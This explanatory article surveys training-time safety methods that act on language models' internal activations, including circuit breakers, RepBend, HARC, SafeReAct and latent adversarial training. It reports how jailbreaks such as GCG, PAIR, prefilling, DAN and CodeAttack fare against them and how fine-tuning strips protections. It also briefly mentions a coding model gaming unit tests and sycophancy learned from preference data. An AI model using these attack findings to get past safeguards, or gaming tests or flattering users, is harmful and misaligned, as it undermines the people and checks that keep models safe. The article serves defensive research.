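# Training-time safety interventions on the internal representations of language models

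## What does it mean to train a model's representations for safety?

Representation-level safety training is a family of methods that make a language model avoid harmful behaviour by acting on the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Developers apply these methods during training, so the effect is stored in the model's weights. Ordinary safety training scores only the text the model produces, not the computation behind it. The newer methods grew out of two older lines of research, one on making image classifiers resistant to doctored pictures and the other on how neural networks encode concepts.

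### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, typically a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block transforms each token's vector on its own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of ways to find and alter a model's internal parts, describe how the blocks communicate. Each one reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back:

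$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \text{attention}(x) + \text{feedforward}(x + \text{attention}(x))$$

The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation, or representation. Weights are the stored numbers that determine what each block computes. Training changes the weights, while the model computes new activations for every text.

Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. To find one, a researcher can collect activations on texts that show a trait and on texts that show its opposite, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. Projection, also called ablation, deletes the part of an activation $x$ that lies along such a direction $v$:

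$$x' = x - \frac{x^{\top}v}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}}\,v$$

It is unclear how widely this picture holds. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) find good support for the claim that models represent some concepts as directions, but they also find that some models have concepts that don't fit this pattern. Deleting one direction may therefore leave part of a concept behind.

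A probe is a small classifier that labels an activation as, for example, "harmful" or "harmless". Probes can detect information that a model's output does not show. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) studies models that operate software tools, where a sequence of steps can be unsafe even if no single message is harmful. Guard models, which screen for danger, missed this kind of risk in their outputs, but their activations represented it along a direction almost at right angles to the one for harmful content. Zhang and colleagues point out that a good probe score shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

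A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, which usually has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation has numbers. Each entry, called a latent, ideally matches a recognisable concept. The approximation loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which replacing activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents reduced the quality of its predictions to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary also depends on the text used to train the SAE. SAEs trained on chat transcripts have a good latent for refusing harmful requests, which those trained on general web text tend to lack.

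Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute and memory. It freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices, whose product is added to those weights.

### Outputs, activations and steering

Refusal training shows a model harmful requests together with polite refusals. Preference training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation (DPO), shows it pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one. The training signal in both depends on text alone. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that this creates a general weakness. Training changes the internal computation only in directions that reduce the error, so it doesn't favour either of two computations that reduce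 the error equally well. For example, a coding model can earn the same reward by solving its task or by reading the answers out of the unit tests.

A loss on activations separates the two. In the notation of Fel and colleagues, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{R} + \lambda\,\omega$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary task loss, $\omega$ measures how far the model's internals violate a stated rule, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rule. The rule can concern expression (the concept should not appear in certain activations or outputs) or reliance (the output should not depend on the concept). The difference matters in practice. A model that screens résumés may well represent an applicant's gender, so long as its score does not depend on it. And a model has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it, which makes wholesale deletion of "harm" from its activations a poor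 design.

Steering also acts on activations, but only while the model runs. An operator adds a vector to the residual stream, or removes one, without changing the weights. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared three kinds of steering with DPO on matched training data, using three open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Under a well-known jailbreak prompt called AIM, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer) was 41.1% for the untreated models, 30.8% with the best steering method and 2.7% after DPO. This is a strong result for changing the weights, but it leaves open how well training with a loss on activations would have done, since the comparison didn't include such a method.

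### The wrapper finding

Training a model on its outputs often leaves its internal mechanisms largely intact, which is a reason to train its representations directly. The best-known evidence for this comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They worked with small transformers whose abilities they could specify exactly. They pretrained one model to count how often a chosen letter, usually *a*, occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, on data where the number of *b*s often exceeded the number of *a*s by exactly one. On those strings, the model could get the right answer by counting the *a*s as before and adding one.

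The model learned the new ability through fine-tuning. When the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the old ability to count *a* came back and the new one faded. A linear probe could also read the count of *a* from the fine-tuned model's activations. The researchers called the small change from fine-tuning a "wrapper" around the old ability, which was still there.

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues used simple children's stories, which are closer to ordinary language. They trained models to write stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop. One fine-tuning recipe reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model whose pretraining had contained no twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model produced them in 56% of stories and the control in 31%.

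These models were small, and a higher learning rate sometimes changed the underlying computation as well. The wrapper appeared most clearly when the data contained a shortcut. The finding is a reason to suspect that safety training in large chat models works the same way, but it doesn't demonstrate this. Researchers have still taken the possibility seriously. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) starts with models that have weak safety behaviour and prunes their most active abilities, such as reasoning, to expose safety features that later training had buried. It then trains the models' activations towards those features.

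### Four situations

How much a suppressed ability matters depends on who might try to recover it. The methods are meant for four situations, and a defence that works in one may be useless in another.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) measured how well refusal training protects Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, against users who can only send prompts. The model complied with 12.4% of plainly worded harmful requests, and with 44.5% when a string of characters found by an automated search was added to the end. The search needs access to some model's weights, but anyone can paste the resulting text into a prompt. Zou, Phan and colleagues argue for training the model's internal representations because attacks vary without end, whereas a harmful answer has to pass through harmful internal states whichever attack produced it. This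 defence depends on how many of those states the training covers, and an attacker who gets the same answer through unfamiliar activations can get past it.

Someone who holds the weights has far more freedom. Anyone can download an open-weight model, delete neurons, add vectors to its activations or fine-tune it on harmful examples without a provider monitoring them. The developer has to build in all protection before release and can't add more to copies already downloaded. The realistic aim here is to make relearning require more examples and training steps, and the story-writing experiment gives an idea of how few it can require.

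A customer who fine-tunes through a provider uploads data and receives a customised model without direct access to its weights. Because the provider runs the training, it can add penalties, freeze parts of the network or test the result. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports from its own tests that even entirely benign examples can compromise the safety of chat models. In the DPO-trained models of Guan and colleagues, fine-tuning on a general set of instructions raised the AIM jailbreak's success rate from 2.7% to 43.6%. The rate for the untreated models rose from 41.1% to 73.5%. The DPO-trained models therefore kept most of their lead, but they were now about as easy to jailbreak as the untreated models had been before fine-tuning.

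In the last situation, a model can learn things the developer did not intend from the developer's own data, with no adversary involved. Fel and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It can emerge from the overall pattern of a preference dataset even when no single example is at fault, so filtering the data example by example will not find it. If the developer can locate the unwanted concept in the model's activations, they at least have a target to train against.

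### From image classifiers to language models

The idea of training against an attacker comes from computer vision. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, nudged every pixel of an image by a small fixed amount in whichever direction most increased the classifier's error. One network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits altered in this way. A network that trained on clean and altered digits together, with the alterations recomputed as it learned, misread 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the procedure into a contest between two optimisers:

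$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner step searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the model's loss on input $x$ with correct label $y$, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. Any guarantee covers only perturbations in $S$, the set that the designer allowed.

Goodfellow and colleagues considered whether to perturb the input or the hidden layers. They found that networks with unbounded activations made those activations very large, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect. This is an early case of circumvention, in which training finds an internal way around a constraint, and the problem has recurred in the field since.

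The other ancestor is representation engineering, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, set out as a programme for reading and controlling concepts in activations. Their reading method, Linear Artificial Tomography, shares the abbreviation LAT with latent adversarial training and has nothing else to do with it. For control they tried steering first, and then a way to make its effect permanent, Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA):

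1. Run the frozen original model on the same request under two opposed instructions, for example to be honest and to be dishonest, and subtract the activations.
2. Add a multiple of that difference to the original model's activations on the plain request. The sum is the target.
3. Train LoRA matrices until the adapted model's activations on the plain request come close to the target.

Once merged into the weights, the LoRA matrices add no computation at run time. The step from steering to representation-level training is the use of a vector as the training target, in place of the text used in ordinary fine-tuning.

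Later methods vary what training does to the vector. Six operations recur:

- **Push activations away.** Training makes the activations on harmful text unlike those of the original model on the same text. Circuit breakers work this way: their loss falls until old and new activations are at right angles.
- **Train under perturbation.** This is the contest from computer vision, moved inside the network. In the version of Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, an adversary adds a vector of limited length to the residual stream to draw out a harmful answer, and the model learns to give the harmless one regardless.
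- **Turn activations to noise.** Training makes the activations on harmful text resemble random numbers, to leave later fine-tuning little to build on.
- **Project a concept out.** The developer deletes a direction or subspace from the activations during fine-tuning, so that the model must learn the task without it.
- **Penalise a feature.** The loss grows with the strength of an unwanted concept in the activations, or with its influence on the output.
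- **Reward a probe score.** In reinforcement learning, a probe reads activations computed on the model's answer, and its score becomes part of the reward.

Disrupting activations can easily also damage ordinary abilities, so researchers usually add a loss term meant to preserve the model's behaviour on harmless text. Zou and colleagues penalise any change in the circuit-breaker model's activations on a retain set of ordinary conversations and correct refusals. Sheshadri and colleagues either mix in normal fine-tuning on harmless chats or penalise changes in the model's predictions on them.

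## How do circuit breakers stop a harmful answer that has begun?

Refusal training mainly shapes how a reply starts. If an attacker gets the model past its opening words, the model tends to continue the harmful answer. Zou and colleagues measured this with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply ("Sure, here's...") and lets the model continue. Prefilling raised the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 12.4% to 84.9%.

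Circuit breakers are meant to stop a harmful answer partway through. A language model writes one token at a time, and Zou and colleagues reason that an attacker has to keep control of every step until the answer is complete, so each step is a chance to interrupt it. Their training method, representation rerouting, changes the model's activations on harmful text so that the model can no longer use them to continue. An attack may still get a harmful answer started, but the text should then break down into nonsense.

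### The harmful set and the retain set

Training requires a circuit-breaker set of harmful text as well as the retain set. To build the circuit-breaker set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers that comply with them. They discarded examples that closely resembled requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they used for testing. The retain set contained ordinary conversations, and they added harmless requests that sound dangerous. They also added examples of correct refusals, but only for Llama-3, which already refuses many harmful requests.

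When a model that already refuses harmful requests reads one, its activations may be those that produce a refusal. Rerouting those activations would damage the refusal and leave the harmful computation unchanged. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful replies in the training data without the requests that prompted them. With no request to refuse, the model processes the reply much as it would if an attack had got past its refusal training.

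On Llama-3, adding text that bypasses refusal lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but also reduced the model's general ability.

### One training step

Each training step compares a frozen copy of the original model with a version that has the same weights plus trainable LoRA matrices in layers 0 to 20.

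1. Run both versions on a batch of harmful text and record the activations at layers 10 and 20. Call the frozen model's activation $h$ and the adapted model's $h'$.
2. Compute the rerouting loss $\mathcal{L}_s$, which is large when $h'$ still points the same way as $h$.
3. Run both versions on a batch from the retain set, record the activations $r$ and $r'$, and compute the retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$, which is the distance between them.
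4. Add the two losses with weights $c_s$ and $c_r$, and adjust the LoRA matrices to reduce the total.

The losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert r - r'\rVert_2$$

The fraction in $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the cosine similarity of the two activations. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

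Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the original model's activation on some harmful text was (3, 4). Early in training, the adapted model's activation might be (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96, and the loss is nearly at its maximum. If training moves the activation to (4, −3), the cosine is (12 − 12)/25 = 0, and so is the loss. Turning it further, to (−3, −4), would make the cosine −1, but ReLU sets that to zero, so going past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss any further. On the retain set, by contrast, even the small shift from (3, 4) to (4, 3) gives a loss of about 1.41, the distance between the two points.

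The cosine doesn't depend on length, so (8, −6) would satisfy the loss as well as (4, −3). The loss also doesn't specify which new direction the activation should take. In two dimensions, only one line is at right angles to the original, but an activation with thousands of numbers can turn in thousands of independent directions, any of which satisfies the loss.

The weights change over the $T$ steps of training:

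$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$ and $T = 150$. The rerouting weight starts at about 10 and the retain weight at about 0. Halfway through training they are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. The retain weight can start low because the two versions of the model are identical at first, so the retain loss has nothing to correct. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

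### Why right angles?

Representation rerouting grew out of RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a method from 2024 for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. RMU also pairs a loss on unwanted text with a retain loss, but it sends all the unwanted activations to one arbitrary place. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, the target is a random vector $u$ of length 1, multiplied by a constant $c$. In the notation used here, training reduces

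$$\lVert h' - c\,u\rVert_2$$

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains that the direction $u$ stays fixed and $c$ determines how far the activations move. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that this works because a random target in a middle layer lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or meaningless text. They also found that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers. Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, sets the length of the target in proportion to the length of the original activation.

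A cosine loss needs no target length. Zou and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring it, since RMU's constant took extensive tuning. On Llama-3, training with RMU's loss failed to converge. On Mistral-7B it worked, and gave a lower average attack success rate than the cosine loss, 2.8% against 7.0%. But it also reduced the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, by more, leaving it at 7.1 against 7.5 with the cosine loss. These results favour the cosine loss for stable training and preserved ability, but they don't show that it is the strongest defence on every model.

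Zou and colleagues also tried using a new random vector as the target at every step. Training on Llama-3 succeeded when the vectors' entries were all positive, but the attack success rate was 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for rerouting. Training failed when the vectors were centred on zero, probably because such vectors cancel out over many steps, whereas positive vectors all point in roughly the same direction.

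### What happens inside the model

Zou and colleagues gave the original Llama-3 and the version trained with circuit breakers a prefilled reply that began to explain how to make an illegal drug. At layer 5, the two models' activations hardly differed. From layer 10 onwards, the cosine similarity between them dropped sharply while the model was still reading the prefilled words. The circuit-breaker model's activations also often became much longer, which the loss neither rewards nor prevents.

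When the researchers put hyphens between the letters of the drug's name, the interruption came later, and Mistral-7B began to write before its activations changed. They say that under attack, replies commonly start out harmful and become meaningless before they reveal anything useful. To avoid showing users gibberish, a developer can add a probe that detects the change in activations, stops the reply and shows a message.

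### How well it worked

The main test used ten conditions, from plainly worded requests to attacks that need full access to the model. An automated classifier labeled the answers, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. The table gives attack success rates before and after rerouting.

| Test | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
| PAIR: another model keeps rewriting the request | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
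| GCG: a search finds a string of characters to append | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
| Input embedding: the attacker optimises vectors in place of words | 92.1% → 15.7% | 80.4% → 9.6% |
| Steering: the attacker adds a harmful direction to the activations | 73.7% → 6.2% | 91.2% → 8.7% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |

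Prefilling attacks are the most direct test of whether circuit breakers can stop a harmful answer that has begun, because the attacker writes the start of the answer. Circuit breakers reduced the success rate of these attacks by one of the largest margins among the attacks tested. PAIR was the most successful attack against the Mistral model with circuit breakers, and still drew harmful answers to nearly a quarter of requests.

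For comparison, the researchers tested R2D2, a version of Mistral trained against GCG. It complied with 7.8% of requests under GCG, slightly fewer than the rerouted model, but with 46.9% after prefilling and 31.7% on average. Zou and colleagues used none of these attacks to train the rerouted model, but they did choose its settings using stored attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. Stronger attacks have since succeeded more often.

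Cygnet is a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. Its attack success rate was zero in nine of the ten conditions and 7.9% under the input embedding attack. It also scored higher than the original model on general ability. Because Cygnet uses several methods, these results don't show how much rerouting contributed.

### Images and tools

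An attacker can also hide an instruction to comply in an image by changing its pixels slightly. Zou and colleagues applied rerouting to the language part of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that accepts images, and left the part that processes images unchanged. In tests on 133 harmful pairs of text and image, the original model complied 91.0% of the time when the images were optimised for the attack, and the rerouted model 14.3%. Giving the original model a written instruction to refuse unsafe questions lowered its compliance to 12.0% without an attack, but it still complied 96.2% of the time with the optimised images.

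Rerouting blocks the harmful text that would follow a doctored image, but the image may still mislead the part of the model that processes images. The old problem of adversarial images therefore remains unsolved, and rerouting does not protect a classifier whose only possible error is a wrong label.

To test tool use, the researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email, and gave Llama-3 the functions to carry them out. Rerouting reduced compliance from 58% to 8%. In a harder version that forced the model to begin its reply with the function's name, a form of prefilling, rerouting reduced compliance from 82% to 14%. The researchers added harmful function calls to the circuit-breaker set for these tests, so the result shows that the method extends to actions when the training data includes them.

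### Changing activations or only watching them

If harmful answers produce recognisable activations, a developer could stop the reply when those activations appear, without changing the model. Zou and colleagues tested this alternative with the same training data. They trained probes to distinguish activations on harmful text from activations on the retain set. They ran the probes on every token of the reply and replaced the reply with a refusal as soon as the probes flagged a token as harmful. They set the threshold so that the probes interrupted about as many harmless conversations as the rerouted model refused.

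Across five of the test conditions, untreated Mistral-7B had an average attack success rate of 80.6%. A linear probe reduced it to 19.0%, a small neural network used as a probe to 14.3%, and rerouting to 11.2%. On Llama-3, the rates were 32.6% untreated, 9.0% and 6.8% with the two probes, and 3.1% with rerouting. On Mistral, the neural network probe had a lower rate than rerouting in two conditions, hand-written jailbreaks and the input embedding attack.

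The small gap understates rerouting's advantage, because GCG and the input embedding attack optimise against the model, including any changes rerouting made to its weights, while nobody optimised an attack to keep the probe's score low. A probe is also a separate component, so anyone who downloads the model can leave it out. For a provider who runs the model on its own servers, the comparison is a good reason to use both rerouting and a probe.

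### Giving harmful activations a destination

Several later methods keep the basic scheme of a frozen copy, harmful text and a retain loss, and change where the harmful activations go. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, introduced RepBend, whose loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_s\rVert_2 - \alpha\lVert v_u\rVert_2 - \beta\,\text{cos}(A_u) + \gamma\,\text{KL}$$

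Here $v_s$ is the change training made to the activations on safe text, and $v_u$ is the change on unsafe text. The loss rewards a small $v_s$ and a large $v_u$. The third term rewards similarity among the activations on unsafe requests, $A_u$, so that the model refuses consistently instead of producing random text. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions on safe text have moved from the original model's.

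Yousefpour and colleagues trained circuit breakers in the same set-up as RepBend and compared the two methods on eight attacks. On Mistral-7B, the average attack success rate was 3.2% for RepBend and 19.2% for the retrained circuit breakers. The circuit-breaker model that Zou and colleagues had released did better than the retrained one, at 11.7%. On Llama-3-8B, the average was 3.1% for RepBend, 8.6% for the retrained circuit breakers and 8.0% for the released model.

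RepBend's weakness is that the second term of its loss has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the loss by pushing unsafe activations further away. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the method can be sensitive to its settings. When Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied RepBend to Qwen-2.5-7B in *HARC*, attacks succeeded only 1.9% of the time, but this low rate means little because the model also refused every harmless request in two tests of over-refusal.

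Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, replace the open-ended push with a comparison of distances. They first note that the rerouting loss is a special case of an older loss for separating classes, $\max(0,\, m - d)$, which penalises two items of different classes if their distance $d$ is less than a margin $m$. Setting $d = 1 - \cos(h, h')$ and $m = 1$ gives the rerouting loss, $\max(0, \cos(h, h'))$. Rerouting therefore separates new harmful activations from old ones, but not from harmless ones.

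Their own loss does both. Let $\bar h$ be the average of the adapted model's activations on the harmful texts in a batch. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \text{ReLU}\big(d(h', \bar h) - d(h', h) + m_h\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \text{ReLU}\big(d(r, r') - d(r', \bar h) + m_b\big)$$

One loss moves each harmful activation until it is closer to the harmful average than to its own original position, by at least the margin $m_h$. The other keeps each harmless activation closer to its original position than to the harmful average, also by a margin. Once both margins hold, the losses are zero and no longer move the activations.

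Simko and colleagues tested whether this carries over to harmful text in unfamiliar forms. They changed the capitalisation of harmful examples or translated them into five languages, then compared how far training had moved the activations for the altered and plain English versions. A ratio of 1 would mean that the defence affected both equally. The lowest ratio for each example averaged 0.63 for circuit breakers, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for the new loss. Part of the circuit breaker's effect therefore depends on the form of the text it was trained on.

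Simko and colleagues also tested input embedding attacks, trying six configurations on each request and counting the most harmful answer. The automated judge StrongREJECT put the attack's success rate at 29.3% for circuit breakers, 39.0% for RepBend and 12.2% for the new loss. The new loss's rate fell to 4.9% when an adversary inside the network supplied harder harmful activations during training. HarmBench's classifier gave much higher figures for the same attack, including 90.2% for circuit breakers. Simko and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's tendency to judge an answer by its opening, even if the rest is nonsense. It may therefore count an attack as successful when the defence let the answer begin and then ruined it. The disagreement also makes attack success rates from different judges hard to compare.

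### Keeping harmless neighbours out of the way

A question about a drug's health effects produces activations close to those of a request for instructions to make the drug. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *X-Boundary* that circuit breakers disturb both. Distinguishing harmless questions from harmful requests mattered more than usual in their work because they were studying multi-turn jailbreaks, which approach a harmful goal through a series of mild questions.

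The method adds a third loss to the usual rerouting and retain losses. This loss takes pairs of a refusal and a harmless answer on a sensitive topic, and pushes the refusal's activations to right angles with those of the harmless answer. Because the rerouting and retain losses together move most harmful activations close to those of refusals, separating refusals from harmless answers also separates harmful text from harmless answers.

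X-Boundary's extra loss made the model no more robust than circuit breakers did. Both methods cut the success rate of ActorAttack, a multi-turn jailbreak, on Llama-3-8B from 58.5% to 16.5%. But X-Boundary caused less over-refusal. On one test of harmless requests, the model trained with circuit breakers refused 36.0%, while the one trained with X-Boundary refused 8.0%, the same as the original model.

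### Dependence on the harmful examples

Circuit breakers do not work equally well on every model. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* applied them to four reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. On the one built from Llama, harmful answers on a standard set of requests fell from 33% to 2%. On the three built from Qwen, the rates went from 45% to 47%, from 43% to 41% and from 23% to 17%. The paper suggests that the Qwen-based models write in a style unlike the replies in the circuit-breaker training set, so training on those replies barely affects the activations these models use.

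Chua and colleagues found something similar in an ordinary chat model, Qwen-2.5-7B, where circuit breakers lowered the average success rate of four attacks only from 63.2% to 50.9%. But Lu and colleagues got good results on a Qwen model of the same generation and size. After they added harmful multi-turn conversations to the circuit-breaker set, ActorAttack's success rate fell from 76.0% to 15.5%. The Qwen models themselves are unlikely to explain the difference, which fits the view that the harmful examples have to resemble what the model would write under the attack in question.

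*Finding and Reactivating* proposes SafeReAct, which uses harmful requests in training but no harmful replies. Its target is the activations the model itself produces when it has been pruned and the request includes a reminder to be safe. A retain loss keeps activations on reasoning problems fixed, and the weight schedule is the same as for circuit breakers. After training, all four models gave harmful answers to at most 1% of requests on two benchmarks.

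The comparison is less decisive than it looks. The experiment applied circuit breakers to every fifth layer, as SafeReAct does, rather than to the two layers that Zou and colleagues had selected. The researchers also used one of the two benchmarks to decide how much to prune. Finally, the figures are for the benchmarks' harmful requests, so they show that refusal has returned, but not whether the model can resist an attacker who gets past it.

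*TraceRouter++* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also moves harmful activations towards safe ones. The researchers object to suppressing isolated neurons or features because, they argue, harmful content travels through many layers and can take another route around the block. Their method finds the layer where harmful and harmless prompts begin to diverge, uses a sparse autoencoder to pick out features that are more active on the harmful prompts, and switches those features off to see which later activations depend on them. It then shifts only those activations towards their usual values on safe text, which is closer to steering than to a new training loss.

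### Linking recognition to refusal

HARC, a method from Chua and colleagues, aims to make the model refuse, whereas circuit breakers make it produce nonsense. It builds on the finding that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. The researchers read the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal direction at the tokens that follow, just before the reply. They then examined how successful jailbreaks affected each.

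DAN, a prompt that asks the model to play a character without rules, suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal in place. PAIR's rewritten requests suppressed the harmfulness signal but left refusal in place. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both. Once the model had started to answer, the harmfulness signal came back strongly for DAN and PAIR and weakly for CodeAttack, but too late to change the reply.

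HARC trains the two signals to occur together. On harmful text, the loss is

$$\max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosines of the activations with the two directions, and $m$ is the level that both should reach. On harmless text, any positive cosine adds to the loss. The same rule applies to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions measured there. Because training gradually shifts the directions, the researchers measure them again every 200 steps. Two further terms train the model on the text of refusals and hold its predictions on harmless requests close to the original's.

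HARC reduced the average success rate of four attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 43.0% to 9.2%, compared with 12.0% for circuit breakers. On Qwen-2.5-7B, where circuit breakers had done little, the rate with HARC was 13.3%. Fine-tuning on the same data using only the text of refusals gave rates of 15.7% on Llama and 25.7% on Qwen, so the losses on activations provided some benefit beyond ordinary training.

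The method can only strengthen a signal that already exists. CodeAttack's prompts produce almost no such signal, and the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The narrow change to the weights also seems easy to reverse, since fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples broke it.

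## How does training under perturbed activations make a model more robust?

Circuit breakers work well only when the harmful examples in training resemble what the model would write under attack. Latent adversarial training (LAT) reduces this dependence by searching for harmful internal states during training. An optimisation procedure called the adversary perturbs the activations, and the model learns to answer harmlessly anyway.

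### From altered prompts to altered activations

LAT adapts a method that Mądry and colleagues developed for image classifiers, in which an inner step searches for the most damaging perturbation and an outer step trains the model to resist it. For language models, the search takes the most compute. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so an adversary that works on prompts has to try one string of text after another. R2D2, a defence that trains the model against strings found by GCG, took 16 hours on eight GPUs for a model with 7 billion parameters, according to a comparison in *MixAT* (2025).

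Activations are lists of numbers, so the adversary can change them gradually and use gradients to see which change does the most damage. Let $f$ be the part of the model up to a chosen layer and $g$ the part after it. LAT then solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the desired answer to the prompt $x_i$, and $L$ is large when the model gives that answer a low probability. The perturbation $\delta_i$ can have any direction, but its length can't exceed $\epsilon$.

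If $f$ only turns tokens into vectors, the procedure is embedding-space adversarial training, also known as continuous adversarial training. LAT perturbs deeper layers. Sheshadri and colleagues prefer these layers because they represent text more abstractly, so one perturbation might stand in for many different prompts. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* tested this idea without using any examples of the failures the training was meant to prevent. LAT usually did better than perturbing the input, both on clean data and on new kinds of attack.

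The drawback is that training may prepare the model for states that no prompt can produce, because an altered activation need not correspond to any text. A real prompt may also produce a harmful state beyond the perturbation limit $\epsilon$.

### Targeted and untargeted adversaries

The formula above describes untargeted LAT, in which the adversary only has to make the desired answer unlikely. It can succeed by making the model write nonsense, which is a poor rehearsal for a jailbreak. Sheshadri and colleagues instead give the adversary a specific harmful answer $\tilde y$ to bring about. Writing $P(\cdot \mid x, \delta)$ for the probabilities of the perturbed model, the adversary reduces

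$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(\tilde y \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(y \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

and the model's training reduces the same expression with the two answers exchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(y \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(\tilde y \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

The last term is about 2.3 if the perturbed model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 if that probability is 0.1. Each side now has its own loss, whereas in the original contest the two sides optimize a single quantity in opposite directions.

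On Llama-3-8B, the untargeted version gave similar or slightly weaker protection against most attacks, but much weaker protection against prefilling and GCG. Both attacks push the model towards a particular harmful opening, which is close to what the targeted adversary does during training.

A targeted adversary needs some example of the bad behaviour. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier work used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and 150,000 to 200,000 harmless ones, and it replaces them all with 66 statements about personality traits. A follow-up, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), describes how the adversary pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement while training teaches the model to keep disagreeing. The hope is that a model with a more stable character will also refuse harmful requests it never saw in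 training.

### One training step

The jailbreak experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Take a harmful request with a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$. Add a perturbation to the residual stream at four roughly evenly spaced layers (8, 16, 24 and 30), but only at the positions of the request.
2. Compute the attack loss and change all four perturbations slightly in the direction that reduces it.
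3. Measure the length of each perturbation. If it exceeds $\epsilon$, shrink it to length $\epsilon$ without changing its direction. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Keep the perturbations in place and compute the defence loss.
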